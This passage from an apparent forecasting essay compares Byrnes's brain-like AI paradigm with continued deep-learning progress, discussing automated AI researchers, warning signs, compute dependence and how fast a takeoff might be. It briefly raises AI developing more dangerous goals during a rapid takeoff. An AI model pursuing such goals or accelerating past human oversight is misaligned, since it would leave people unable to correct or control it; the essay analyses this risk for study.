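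Byrnes doubts that language models will find the next paradigm by themselves. He expects them to help as search engines and programming tools do. He would hardly care if they did find it, because his concern is what happens afterwards. But it would matter a good deal for the speed of takeoff. Millions of automated researchers would already be at work when the new method appeared, so high optimisation power would coincide with low recalcitrance. The last stage could then be faster than in either AI 2027 or Byrnes's own account, though the earlier stages would still be gradual.

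### What continuity still predicts

If the loop works within deep learning, there should be warning signs, because AI will do part of the research before it does all of it, and progress will speed up noticeably before it speeds up enormously. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace had doubled by November 2026, which may be an early sign. In Byrnes's account, by contrast, the only precursors might be toy models in papers that few people read.

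The warning could be short, though. At 5.5 steps a year, a company that published its measurements every quarter would report a gain of about 1.4 steps each time, more than a year's progress at the old rate. Outsiders would learn of the gain even later if the company kept its newest models for internal use.

Continuity also implies that takeoff will depend on large amounts of compute. Many past algorithms work better at scale, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress would fail unless they also limited compute. The paper notes that the same fact could support an argument for or against a software intelligence explosion. Existing algorithms would stop improving if the stock of chips were fixed, but automated researchers could use a large stock to look for improvements that small experiments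 miss. Dependence on compute would also limit the number of leading developers. A brain-like paradigm could bring in many more and, in Byrnes's view, produce AI with more dangerous goals.

A takeoff within deep learning should last months rather than days, because large training runs and experiments take time. Byrnes's paradigm would largely avoid these delays, because its training runs would need few chips and would last about two weeks from the start. A takeoff of only days would therefore be strong evidence of a paradigm change, while an eight-month takeoff could happen with or without one.
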